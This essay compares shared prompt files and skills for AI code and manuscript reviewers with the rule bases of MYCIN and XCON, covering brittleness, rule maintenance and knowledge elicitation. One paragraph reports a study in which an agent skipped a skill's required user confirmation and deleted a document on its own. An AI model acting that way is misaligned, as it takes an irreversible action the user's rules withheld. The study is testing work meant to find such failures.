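# Community-written rules for AI reviewers, and what the record of expert systems predicts for them

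## What it means to steer an AI reviewer with written rules

An AI reviewer is a language model that examines work, such as a patch to a program or a draft research paper, and reports problems or a judgement. It often has tools such as code search or a literature database. Programmers and scientists have begun to write files of instructions on what these reviewers should check in their own fields, and to publish the files for others to use and change. A domain rule is a single statement in such a file about what to check or how to judge it.

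Steering an AI reviewer with written rules has a precedent in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reached conclusions by applying rules from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections. Many of these systems were expensive to keep correct, and many failed on cases that nobody had planned for. Shared files for AI reviewers also depend on specialists writing down what they know, so the record of expert systems is a natural place to look for warnings. How far that record applies depends partly on how each kind of system uses a rule.

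### One rule in two machines

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, records each continuous range of memory that a program uses in a virtual memory area, or VMA. Several processors may run kernel code at once, so code must take a lock before it changes a VMA. The "mmap lock" covers all of a program's memory ranges, while a "VMA lock" covers just one. *Process Addresses*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires code to hold the mmap write lock before it takes a VMA write lock. Two tasks that take the same locks in opposite orders can deadlock, each waiting forever for the other. A patch that breaks the required order still compiles, so it makes sense to ask a reviewer to check the order.

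In an expert system the convention would go into a rule base, a set of if-then rules that a conventional program applies exactly as written. The part of the program that applies them is the inference engine. It holds a list of facts, compares them with the conditions of the rules, chooses a rule whose conditions all hold, and carries out that rule's action. Engineers call this last step firing the rule. The action often adds a new fact, which may satisfy another rule, and the engine repeats the cycle until nothing more applies. Two rules would do for the lock:

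```
Rule 1
IF    function F calls vma_start_write() at line L
AND   no fact records that F holds the mmap write lock at line L
THEN  record a lock-order violation at line L

Rule 2
IF    there is a lock-order violation at line L
AND   the patch added line L
THEN  report line L to the author
```

Suppose a patch adds a function, grow_region(), that calls vma_start_write() at line 40. A separate program reads the patch and supplies those two facts. Neither fact is about the mmap write lock, so the engine fires rule 1 and records a violation at line 40. That new fact satisfies rule 2, so the author gets a report. The same facts always produce the same report, and a log of the fired rules shows why. Some engines, including MYCIN's, work backwards from a question to the facts that would settle it, but they apply the rules just as literally.

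Suppose that grow_region() is a helper, and that every function calling it takes the mmap write lock first. The code is correct, but the engine still reports it because nobody wrote a condition about callers. That report is a false positive, meaning the reported problem isn't real. The engine can just as easily miss a real problem. Another kernel function, vma_start_write_killable(), takes the same VMA lock, but rule 1 doesn't cover it. The engine won't flag that call in a patch until someone notices the gap and writes another rule.

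For an AI reviewer, the convention is a sentence of ordinary English in the model's context, the text it works from. The model writes its review from everything in that context, including the patch, the other rules and any files it has opened, with no component that compares conditions with facts. It may trace grow_region() to its callers and find the lock there. It may apply the same rule to the "killable" function, although no rule names it. It can also attempt rules that don't fit the if-then form. The kernel documentation requires code to hold a page table's lock when changing an entry, except where "you can safely assume nobody can access the page tables concurrently". An inference engine can't apply that exception until someone has specified the situations in which the assumption is safe.

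The drawback is that nothing forces the model to apply the rule. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a guide to its coding agent's standing instruction files, describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". If two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. The model also follows longer files less reliably, so Anthropic advises keeping each under 200 lines. Its code review service gives one file, REVIEW.md, a stronger position by pasting it into the instructions of every agent in the review, ahead of the default guidance. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a long file weakens the effect of the most important rules. An expert system's engine, by contrast, applies its first rule just as faithfully after a thousandth is added, though the two may well conflict.

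Written rules can still change a review a great deal. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's reviewer on known rule violations and safe counterexamples. The reviewer made 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% without them. OpenAI was testing its own product, Srikanth does not give the number of cases, and the required findings were by design the ones that the rules described. The gap is still hard to dismiss, but the model also made more than half of those findings without the rules. Srikanth also found that broad instructions easily created noise, and that small sets of rules worked better when each rule gave a safe alternative.

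Skills that act on a user's behalf provide less encouraging evidence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, built a tester that turns each written safety rule into a sequence of actions that should never appear in an agent's log, then generates ordinary requests that might produce it. The tester found violations in 120 of 402 public skills, or 29.9%. One skill for managing documents required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before a deletion. The agent was running on its own, so it treated the clause as inapplicable and deleted the document without asking. Because the tester looked for failures, the figure shows how many skills can break their own rules, not how often they do so in everyday use. Some violations also arose because a skill's script lacked a safeguard described in its instructions. The rules also governed actions, and a reviewer that misreads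 a rule usually does less damage than an agent that deletes a file. But the deletion resulted from how a model read a conditional clause, and rules for reviewers contain many such clauses.

DEPT is a conventional program, though not an expert system, that watches a running kernel for deadlocks, which are waits that can never end. Without detailed annotations in the code, it can produce many false positives that people have to check. In *DEPT (the dependency tracker) as AI review prompt*, Yoo (2026) suggested writing out DEPT's model of dependencies as a prompt, so that an AI reviewer could both find the deadlocks and discard the false alarms. This would replace a program that applies its rules literally with a reviewer that interprets them, which might leave people with less to check. Yoo offered this as an idea and had no test results.

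### How a skill reaches the model

A rule library is a shared collection of prompt files or skills that a language model reads as text before or during its work. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions. The folder may also hold reference documents, scripts and templates. The tool or its user decides when to give the model a plain prompt file, while a skill leaves more of that decision to the agent.

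Agent Skills' *Specification* defines an open format for such folders, in which an agent reads these parts in stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task matches a description, the agent loads all of SKILL.md, which the format's designers recommend keeping below 5,000 tokens. It opens the attached files only if the task requires them.

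Suppose a skill for kernel locks has the description "Checks lock order. Use when a patch changes memory-management code." When a patch changes that code, the agent matches it to the description and reads SKILL.md, which adds the lock-order rule to the context. SKILL.md also points to a reference file that lists which lock protects which field, and the agent opens it if the patch changes one of those fields. Now suppose a patch to a graphics driver takes a VMA lock. The description does not mention drivers, so the agent may never open the skill. If it doesn't, even a well-written rule has no effect on the review.

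Loading skills in stages saves space in the model's context. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, measured their own library of 163 skills for research work. The descriptions take 14,246 tokens, or 7.1% of a 200,000-token context. The full instruction files take 482,506 tokens and the reference documents almost 2.5 million, so neither set would fit. An agent can therefore choose among all 163 skills, provided that the descriptions, with a median length of 67 tokens, are enough to identify the right one.

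An agent will fail to load a skill it needs if the skill's description is too narrow, and will load it for unrelated tasks if the description is too broad. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* says the same request may also trigger a skill on one run and not on the next, and advises skill writers to try about 20 requests three times each and count how often the skill loads. Agents may also skip a skill when a task looks simple enough to do without help. This is a problem for a reviewer because patches that break a local convention can look like routine tidying.

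### Why communities write the rules themselves

General models have broad knowledge of programming and science, but they often lack the conventions of a particular project or field. Srikanth gives the example of a notification inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It is labeled "experimental", and a programmer might reasonably rename it during a clean-up. The change would compile, but it would cut off another OpenAI product that listens for the old name, and nothing in the changed lines shows this. The team's rule requires reviewers to treat that family of names as a commitment to outside users, even while it is experimental.

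A research agent that counts 100 cells from each of three mice as 300 independent observations will write working code but produce an invalid analysis. Kassis and colleagues wrote a rule that the sample size in this case is three. Another of their skills warns that if a laboratory processed all its treated samples on one day and all its controls on another, no analysis can recover the effect. These conventions are already in print, but they are scattered across software manuals, reporting guidelines and the habits of particular fields. Other conventions may not be in print at all. In *Re: Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility*, Mason (2026) quotes the computer scientist Julia Lawall on "the invariants that exist in the head of the developer".

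Reviewers who know what to look for have limited time. Srikanth reports that the weekly number of proposed code changes at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, largely because coding agents can take on bigger pieces of work. Each change waits for one of these reviewers, and a written rule lets them explain a point once.

A team can do all this in private, but Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia argues for doing it in public. Turner published a skill for reviewing manuscripts before submission, which has Claude, Anthropic's model, search the research literature through a service called Consensus. Claude checks whether the paper's central claims hold up, whether it leaves out important recent work, and whether newer methods have replaced the ones it uses. It then produces a structured report with a recommendation and a log of every search. In *A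 Claude skill for pre-submission peer review*, Turner (2026) suspects that commercial review services privately do much the same thing, with a strong general model and detailed instructions. If the instructions are the valuable part, Turner argues, researchers should develop them in the open, where others can improve them and adapt them to particular fields or journals. Turner adds that authors who run the skill themselves send their unpublished work to fewer companies.

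The claim about commercial services is a guess, and Turner demonstrates the skill on only one published paper, Turner's own, without measuring the review's accuracy. Turner says the skill "leaves a lot to be desired", which is why others are invited to contribute. The argument for adaptation can hold even if this first version is poor. But it depends on people in each field being able to say what their good reviewers look for, and on somebody keeping the text correct afterwards, both of which caused trouble for expert systems.

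### The failures to look for

Brittleness means failing badly, and without warning, on cases that the rule writers did not foresee. The inference engine failed this way twice above, when it reported the correct helper function and when it ignored the "killable" one. A language model can fill some of these gaps from general knowledge, but it can also fill them wrongly in confident prose, which would make the brittleness harder to spot.

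Maintenance decay is a rule's loss of correctness when the world, the software or the other rules change and the rule does not. If kernel developers changed the lock order, both the if-then rule and the English sentence would be wrong, but nothing in their wording would show it. The kernel's own documentation has this problem. It copies lists of lock orderings from comments in the source code, with a note that readers should check the originals in case they have changed.

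Elicitation means getting specialists to state what they know in a form that others or a machine can use. It falls short when an experienced reviewer senses that a patch or a paper is wrong but cannot say why, or offers a tidy rule that differs from what the reviewer really does. Language models complicate elicitation because they can write the first draft. Kassis and colleagues usually start from a model's draft and then correct it by hand. Such a draft may capture what the manuals contain, but a person still has to supply the knowledge that was never written down.

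Open contribution raises two questions that mattered less when a company or a hospital chose its own experts. The first is who may write a rule. A wrong rule in fluent English looks much like a right one, and its author need not be a specialist or even a person. Mason (2026) acknowledges in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that the kernel's guides for AI reviewers are mostly AI-generated. The second question is who is responsible for a rule once it is in use. A rule owner is the person or group responsible for keeping a given rule correct, and Tabba (2026) observes in *Citation Needed* that the kernel's guides have no rule owners.

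The record of expert systems predicts how rules for AI reviewers will fare if the same causes produce the same failures. An out-of-date prompt file would be little evidence of this, since documentation of every kind goes out of date. If brittleness carries over, AI reviewers should go wrong mainly in cases the rules don't cover, without any signal to the reader. If decay does, upkeep should grow with the number of rules and the connections between them, until errors go unfixed because people have stopped paying attention. If elicitation is still the limit, rules should help most with checks that are easy to state, and adding more of them should do little for questions of judgement.

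The prediction fails where a model makes up for the defect, for instance by noticing that the code contradicts a stale rule. It doesn't cover a skill that never loads or a rule that the model reads and disregards, because neither happens in an inference engine. Telling these outcomes apart requires comparing the same model with and without the rules, on work hard enough for a difference to show. Kassis and colleagues ran a matched comparison for another kind of file, a profile of one expert's judgement. Every version scored near the maximum with or without the file, so they could not tell whether the expert's judgement had carried over.

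## MYCIN: getting rules out of experts

In the early 1970s, a few programmers and physicians at Stanford University began work on MYCIN and faced the practical question of whether an expert's judgement survives being turned into written rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) gathered the project's papers and lessons in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, reviews the evidence that physicians needed help with antibiotics. At one community hospital, a panel of experts examined the treatment of 340 patients and judged only 13% of the decisions rational. Choosing antibiotics was hard because a laboratory usually needed a day or two to identify an organism, and a very sick patient could not wait that long. The physician had to work out which organisms were likely and choose drugs to cover them.

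### Interviews and prototypes

Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student also training in computer science, got MYCIN's medical knowledge from two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The group first considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked facts, but Cohen and Axline found if-then rules easier to follow and criticise. Shortliffe quickly built a working prototype so the two physicians could see at their meetings what the program concluded from their rules.

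*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the book, reproduces a session from 1974 in which a user enters a rule in rough English: if the organism is a gram-negative rod (a class of bacteria), grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then "it is probably a bacteroides". MYCIN prompts the user to rate how certain this is from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program then prints its own version of the rule for the user to approve.

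Most rules took longer than that. An expert told a knowledge engineer, the programmer who turns an expert's statements into rules, what to add or change. The engineer made the change and reran old cases. If the advice on an old case had got worse, the two discussed it and started again. Otherwise the expert tried new cases until the program got one wrong. The team kept a library of test cases, ran them overnight, and recorded every difference in the advice. Programmers now call a stored example with a known right answer a regression case. By the end MYCIN had 450 rules, about 1,000 further facts in tables, and a list of 120 organisms.

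### Certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's rules offered evidence and not proof, so each carried a number called a certainty factor. The team asked its experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the rule's conditions held. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, relates the answer to probability. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis h, the certainty factor is roughly

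```
CF = (P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))
```

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence e, and P(h given e) is the probability after it. The denominator is the initial doubt, so a factor of 0.4 means that the evidence removes 40% of that doubt. A physician who had thought the hypothesis 50% likely would now think it 70% likely.

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors A and B, MYCIN combines them like this:

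```
combined CF = A + B × (1 − A)
```

For example, suppose an adult has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and laboratory tests have not yet identified the organism. The patient takes corticosteroids, which under one rule is evidence for the bacterium *E. coli* with a factor of 0.4. The patient is also an alcoholic, which under another rule is evidence with a factor of 0.2. The second factor removes a fifth of the remaining doubt, so the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. If a blood test then shows very few white cells, a third rule applies with a factor of 0.75, and the total rises to 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.88. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total.

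That 0.88 is probably too high. Steroids, alcoholism and a low white cell count all point to *E. coli* partly because they weaken the body's defences. The formula treats them as separate evidence, and nothing in the program stopped it from counting that shared reason three times. The physicians had to notice such overlaps themselves and lower the numbers.

MYCIN also ignored any conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less. Two rules that each support an organism with a factor of 0.1 combine to only 0.19, so MYCIN would ignore that organism, but a third such rule would raise the factor to 0.27 and MYCIN would consider it. Rule writers sometimes chose their numbers with this threshold in mind. The team had assumed that an expert could write a rule without looking at the others or learning how the engine combined them, and had to give up both assumptions.

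The numbers did not have to be exact. The experts needed only four or five levels of strength, and changing a 0.7 to a 0.8 did not disrupt the program. MYCIN's builders later conceded that their attempt to derive the scheme from probability theory was flawed, because the experts' numbers mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The scheme still worked well enough to group the likely organisms, which was what choosing drugs required.

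### The blinded evaluation

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program with physicians. The study first appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

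Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
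|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The judges often disagreed, so its 65% doesn't mean that a third of its advice was dangerous. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it chose penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs or a different combination.

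This is still strong evidence that rules from specialists can reproduce specialist judgement, at least within a narrow field. Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to thoroughness, since the program checked for rare diseases every time. Prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times, and five of those misses involved a single case of tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN treated it correctly, and one of its clues was a headache that had begun a week before the patient came to hospital. The test did not show how the program would perform with a hurried physician entering the data, because it used tidy summaries of each patient's history.

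### Why physicians did not use it

MYCIN's builders planned to test it on the hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious disease rules in 1978. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. A physician could not enter an important fact until the program prompted for it. The software ran only on expensive research machines, and it covered too few infections to be worth the trouble. Physicians at the teaching hospital also felt little need for the help.

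MYCIN's builders had believed that people would adopt a program simply because it solved a real problem well, but they later called this belief "naive". *Explanation as a Topic* describes a survey of 200 physicians, which found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a program of this kind. MYCIN could display the rules behind a question or a conclusion, but it could not explain to a physician why a rule was correct.

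MYCIN's fate is weak evidence against storing expertise as rules, because most of the obstacles were the typing, the hardware and the narrow coverage. An AI reviewer that reads a patch or a manuscript directly avoids the typing. The missing explanations, however, came from the way the team had gathered the rules.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, who helped lead an earlier Stanford program for chemists called DENDRAL, argued in 1977 that the hardest part of building such systems was getting the knowledge into them. This became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The Stanford group later removed MYCIN's medical rules to make EMYCIN, an empty engine that others could fill with rules for their own fields. EMYCIN's users didn't have to write an engine, but they still had to interview experts. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, still called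 the problem a "well-known and crucial bottleneck".

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, discovered how much the interviews had missed when he wrote GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey (1983) pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician who knows this can decide to break the rule when the infection is likely to kill the child. Neither MYCIN nor a student who learned only the rule could make that decision. Wallis and Shortliffe noticed a similar gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics without mentioning that they work better together.

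The rules also hid the strategy behind them. The rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17, so that MYCIN won't ask whether a small child drinks. In the rule base this check looks like one more medical condition, although it is there to control which questions MYCIN asks. In other places the order meant nothing, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them. Someone reading the rules couldn't tell a deliberate order from an accidental one. When Clancey set out to reorganise the rule base, it took many hours with the original authors to recover what they had intended.

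For this reason the builders declined to publish MYCIN's rules for physicians and students to read, explaining that the rules made sense inside the program but not as text. A shared prompt file has an advantage here, since its readers and the model work from the same sentences. But it can leave out the reasons for its rules just as easily, and then it gives neither the model nor the next contributor a way to judge when an exception is safe.

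Clancey found that even when asked to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Some gave a justification, but so slowly and tentatively that it clearly wasn't how they had been thinking. Clancey suggests that with practice they had stopped thinking through the intermediate steps, because those steps hardly ever change from one patient to the next.

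Experts' summaries of their rules could also be simpler than the rules. One rule interprets the amount of protein in the fluid around the brain and spine. The expert summarized it as saying that a value under 40 suggests a virus, and one over 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The rule divides the values into five ranges and gives each kind of infection a separate weight in each range. Between 41 and 100, which the summary skips, the weights still favour a virus. First drafts of rules also tended to be too general, and the experts usually discovered this only when they saw the program handle a case.

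This evidence comes from programmers describing their own project, not from a controlled comparison of what physicians said with what they did in practice. Still, it suggests that an expert's first statement of a rule is likely to need revision, and that the expert will find the errors more easily in worked cases than by rereading the text.

### Letting experts correct the rules

Randall Davis built a program called TEIRESIAS around that idea. He wanted experts to find and repair faults in MYCIN's rules without a programmer's help (Davis 1979, *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*). TEIRESIAS showed a physician a case that MYCIN had got wrong, along with the rules it had used, and asked what the physician knew that was not in MYCIN's rules. Asking what a program ought to know about patients would have been far too broad.

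In the published session, MYCIN wrongly names the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and misses two others. TEIRESIAS traces the mistake to the rule responsible, which applied only because MYCIN had not determined the organism's general category. It lists the rules that could have supplied the category and asks whether any of them should have applied. The expert answers that they are all correct but one is missing, and types it in. TEIRESIAS misreads the new rule at first, and the expert corrects the reading. The program then points out that similar rules usually also mention how the organism entered the body, and offers to add that condition. It asks why the expert wrote the rule, stores the answer with the author's name and the date, and reruns the case, this time without any of the three errors.

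The demonstration's conditions favoured TEIRESIAS. Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule, and the "expert" in the log is a Dr. Davis. He acknowledged that fixing one rule at a time suits a nearly finished rule base, and that the program's suggestions could mislead an expert further if the existing rules were wrong. The infectious disease specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS. In *Knowledge Engineering*, the team admits that it found tools for programmers easier to build than tools for experts, and that it had underestimated how much an expert needs to know about the whole system.

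Recording reasons was still sensible, because MYCIN's experts sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule and wondered why anyone had added it. The inference engine could only print a recorded reason, but a language model can read it together with the rule and may use it to judge whether the rule fits the case.

TEIRESIAS did not settle disagreements between experts, and the team had no other tool that did. Their best answer was to make one person the "czar" of the knowledge base, responsible for keeping the rules consistent. The czar owned all 450 rules, an arrangement that would be harder to maintain in systems with thousands of rules, such as XCON. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later observed that the group had treated knowledge as something to transfer from experts to users. They had not considered that the people who used the rules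 might own and maintain them together.

### Outside the rules

MYCIN achieved its results within a carefully chosen field, and its performance could collapse just outside it. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, once told the program that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient. MYCIN accepted this, although it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, because nobody had connected that rule to the places a sample could come from. Users without medical training found similar faults by accident.

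McCarthy was trying to trick the program, and a physician would be unlikely to type such a thing. Clancey's example is harder to dismiss. People normally caught one form of meningitis, caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley. It then appeared among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been there, because freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A specialist could work this out from knowing how the disease spreads. MYCIN had only the usual associations between symptoms, circumstances and organisms, so it had no basis for working out what had happened when the circumstances changed.

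The computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave the best-known diagnosis of this brittleness. In a 1986 article in *AI Magazine*, Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd argued that expert systems failed on unforeseen problems because they had no general knowledge of the world. They blamed the same lack for the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, since a program with almost no knowledge is very hard to teach. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in formal logic. He hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn much of the rest by reading.

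Work on Cyc continued for decades, from the mid-1990s at a company called Cycorp, and produced millions of statements and some commercial uses. Cyc never became the general foundation for other programs that Lenat had intended, and people kept adding knowledge to it by hand. Other projects asked volunteers for everyday facts. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc's explicit knowledge with language models, which had by then learned a lot of common sense from text without anyone writing it out as rules.

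## XCON: keeping thousands of rules correct

MYCIN never went into regular use, so it offers little evidence about how much work it takes to maintain a rule base. XCON, short for "expert configurer", offers more. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer manufacturer, began relying on this expert system in January 1980 and kept changing the rules for years as the company's products changed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed the program under the name R1.

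### Checking and completing an order

Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were unique. About a fifth of orders lacked something essential. Before assembly, a technical editor had to spot what was missing and work out where every part would go. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this job with conventional programs. XCON read an order, added the missing parts, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

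*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the task for one computer, the VAX-11/780. Customers could choose from about 420 components, and 20 sample orders contained 88 components each on average. The constraints on combining them were fiddly. For example, circuit boards plug into a backplane, a row of sockets inside a box, and a box holds five small backplanes. A large backplane can usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because those two positions draw on different power regulators and all the boards in one backplane must share a regulator. Six to nine months could pass between an order and its assembly, so Digital wanted to catch such problems early.

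### How the rules worked

Unlike MYCIN, XCON worked forwards, from the order to a finished layout. Its engine kept facts about the parts and the unfinished layout in a working memory that every rule could read and change. It fired rules about 1,000 times on an average order.

Roughly, one rule installs a power supply in a cabinet if XCON is assigning power supplies, a circuit module already has a place in that cabinet, the cabinet has room for the module's supply, and a supply is available. A more specific rule covers the unibus adaptor, a module that links the processor to a group of other devices. This module also needs a particular regulator, so the rule installs a supply and a regulator together.

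Both rules match when the module is a unibus adaptor. The engine then selects the specific rule, because the facts that satisfy it include all the facts that satisfy the general rule and at least one more. McDermott relied heavily on this behavior. He also divided the work into subtasks, which he called contexts, and wrote each rule so it could fire only in its own context. The version he described in 1980 had 84 contexts for configuring orders, with about eight rules in each.

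### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott's *The Formative Years* covers the program's growth up to the end of 1980. *R1 And Beyond*, by Stephen Polit of Digital, continues the account to 1984, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives a later count.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders | McDermott |
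| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its output for five months | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott's group had rewritten it | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | It had several new abilities | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff took over maintenance | Polit |
| 1984 | 2,500 | It covered every VAX-11 model made in the United States | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital was writing a successor | Soloway and colleagues |

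Later accounts often mention 10,000 rules. Counts vary, however, and Wright (1993) gives about 6,000 as a high estimate.

The early growth came mostly from exceptions. McDermott had thought the prototype contained about half the knowledge it needed, but the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. As with MYCIN, the experts remembered many conditions only when they saw the program make a mistake. McDermott would find the rule responsible, copy it, and add a condition to the copy. This was quick, but it left two similar rules where there had been one.

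When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in a newer version of its language, 500 rules did slightly more than the old 750 had. About 150 of the old rules disappeared because the group removed duplication, replaced several narrow rules with a general one, or simplified the method. McDermott had not expected such a reduction. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a "convoluted" rule base, and that one rewrite would probably not be enough.

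Then Digital's requirements changed. Adding missing parts to orders was one of the main reasons for building XCON, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained that it always did this. The factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott and two of Digital's staff added about 50 rules so that the program could configure an incomplete order both with and without the missing parts. Another 100 rules handled special instructions from large customers, 100 arranged the cabinets in a room, and 100 filled gaps that users had reported.

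By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. Wright cites a similar estimate from Digital that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed annually. Much of this work would have been needed whatever format the knowledge was stored in, because Digital kept releasing new parts.

### What the tests missed

Digital tested XCON thoroughly before using it. Six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders in late 1979 and found 12 errors, all easy to fix. Experts then examined its output on more than 300 further orders and rejected only nine configurations. Digital expected the program to configure at least 90% of orders correctly, but from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of them.

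The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in typing the order, and complaints about correct configurations. Wrong or missing rules therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the reports, which would be about 16% of orders. Digital was also introducing XCON at all its American assembly plants during those months, and McDermott's group had just rewritten it, so the problems may have had more than one cause. McDermott attributed them to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders so far.

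His earlier figures support this. In the 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules fired every time and another third never fired. A maintainer who used those orders as regression cases could have broken any of the unused rules without seeing a difference. McDermott suspected that 200 orders would leave very few rules unused, but a rule can fire correctly on one order and still be wrong for a combination of parts that nobody has tried.

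### How one rule could upset another

In 1980 McDermott wrote that refining and extending a system of this kind was "quite easy". Seven years later Soloway and colleagues found that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Both descriptions are plausible, given how the contexts worked.

Leaving aside the rules that only printed results, the 1980 version had 666 rules, which make about 221,000 possible pairs, too many for a maintainer to consider one by one. But the rules were divided among 84 contexts, and rules from different contexts could not compete to fire at the same moment. With about eight rules in each context, and so 28 pairs, only about 2,350 pairs could compete. McDermott could usually read the few rules around a faulty one and see what a correction would do. He found that harmful side effects were rare and seldom spread beyond the context.

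All the contexts shared one working memory, however. Before a rule could place a board, for example, it needed the length of the cable path so far. That length depended on decisions about boxes and cabinets that other rules had made in earlier contexts. Changing how XCON assigned boxes could therefore alter where it put the boards, even though the two sets of rules were in different places and neither referred to the other.

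The order in which rules fired was also hard to see from their text. Each context had a rule that amounted to "if this context is active, leave it". Taken literally, it would end every subtask before any work had begun. It worked only because it was the most general rule in its context, so the engine fired it last, which a new maintainer could not tell from its wording. McDermott later realised that one general rule could replace all 84 of these, and admitted that this was embarrassing.

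Programmers had similar trouble with other rule bases. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a 1987 University of Maryland report, lists rules that become eligible to fire when they shouldn't, rules that fire in the wrong order, and programs that are hard to modify. It attributes all three problems to how rule-based languages control which rule fires next.

A small invented example, loosely based on the power supply rules, shows how an addition can do damage. Suppose that XCON has these two rules:

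```
General rule
IF    XCON is assigning power supplies
AND   module M is in a cabinet and has no power supply
AND   power supply S is free
THEN  install S for M

Adaptor rule
IF    XCON is assigning power supplies
AND   module M is in a cabinet and has no power supply
AND   M is a unibus adaptor
AND   power supply S is free
AND   regulator R is free
THEN  install S and R for M
```

Digital now brings out a taller cabinet, in which power supplies must go in the upper bay. A maintainer copies the general rule and adds a condition:

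```
Tall-cabinet rule
IF    XCON is assigning power supplies
AND   module M is in a cabinet and has no power supply
AND   the cabinet is the tall model
AND   power supply S is free
THEN  install S for M in the upper bay
```

The maintainer tests an ordinary module in a tall cabinet, and the supply goes in the upper bay. An old test with a unibus adaptor in a standard cabinet still gives the right answer. Then a customer orders a unibus adaptor in a tall cabinet. The adaptor rule and the tall-cabinet rule both match, but neither is a special case of the other, since one depends on a fact about a regulator and the other on a fact about the cabinet. The engine has to choose between them some other way, such as by preferring the rule that matches the newest fact.

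If the fact about the cabinet is newer, the tall-cabinet rule fires and installs a power supply. The module no longer lacks a supply, so the adaptor rule stops matching and the regulator never goes in. Nobody has edited the adaptor rule, it is still correct about adaptors, and the engine reports no error. On another order, where the fact about the regulator is newer, the adaptor rule would fire and the supply might go in the wrong bay.

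The maintainer can fix this with a fourth rule for adaptors in tall cabinets. But if five independent features could each require special treatment at the same step, the maintainer would have 32 combinations to consider. Most might never occur in a real order, and the maintainer would need to know which ones could.

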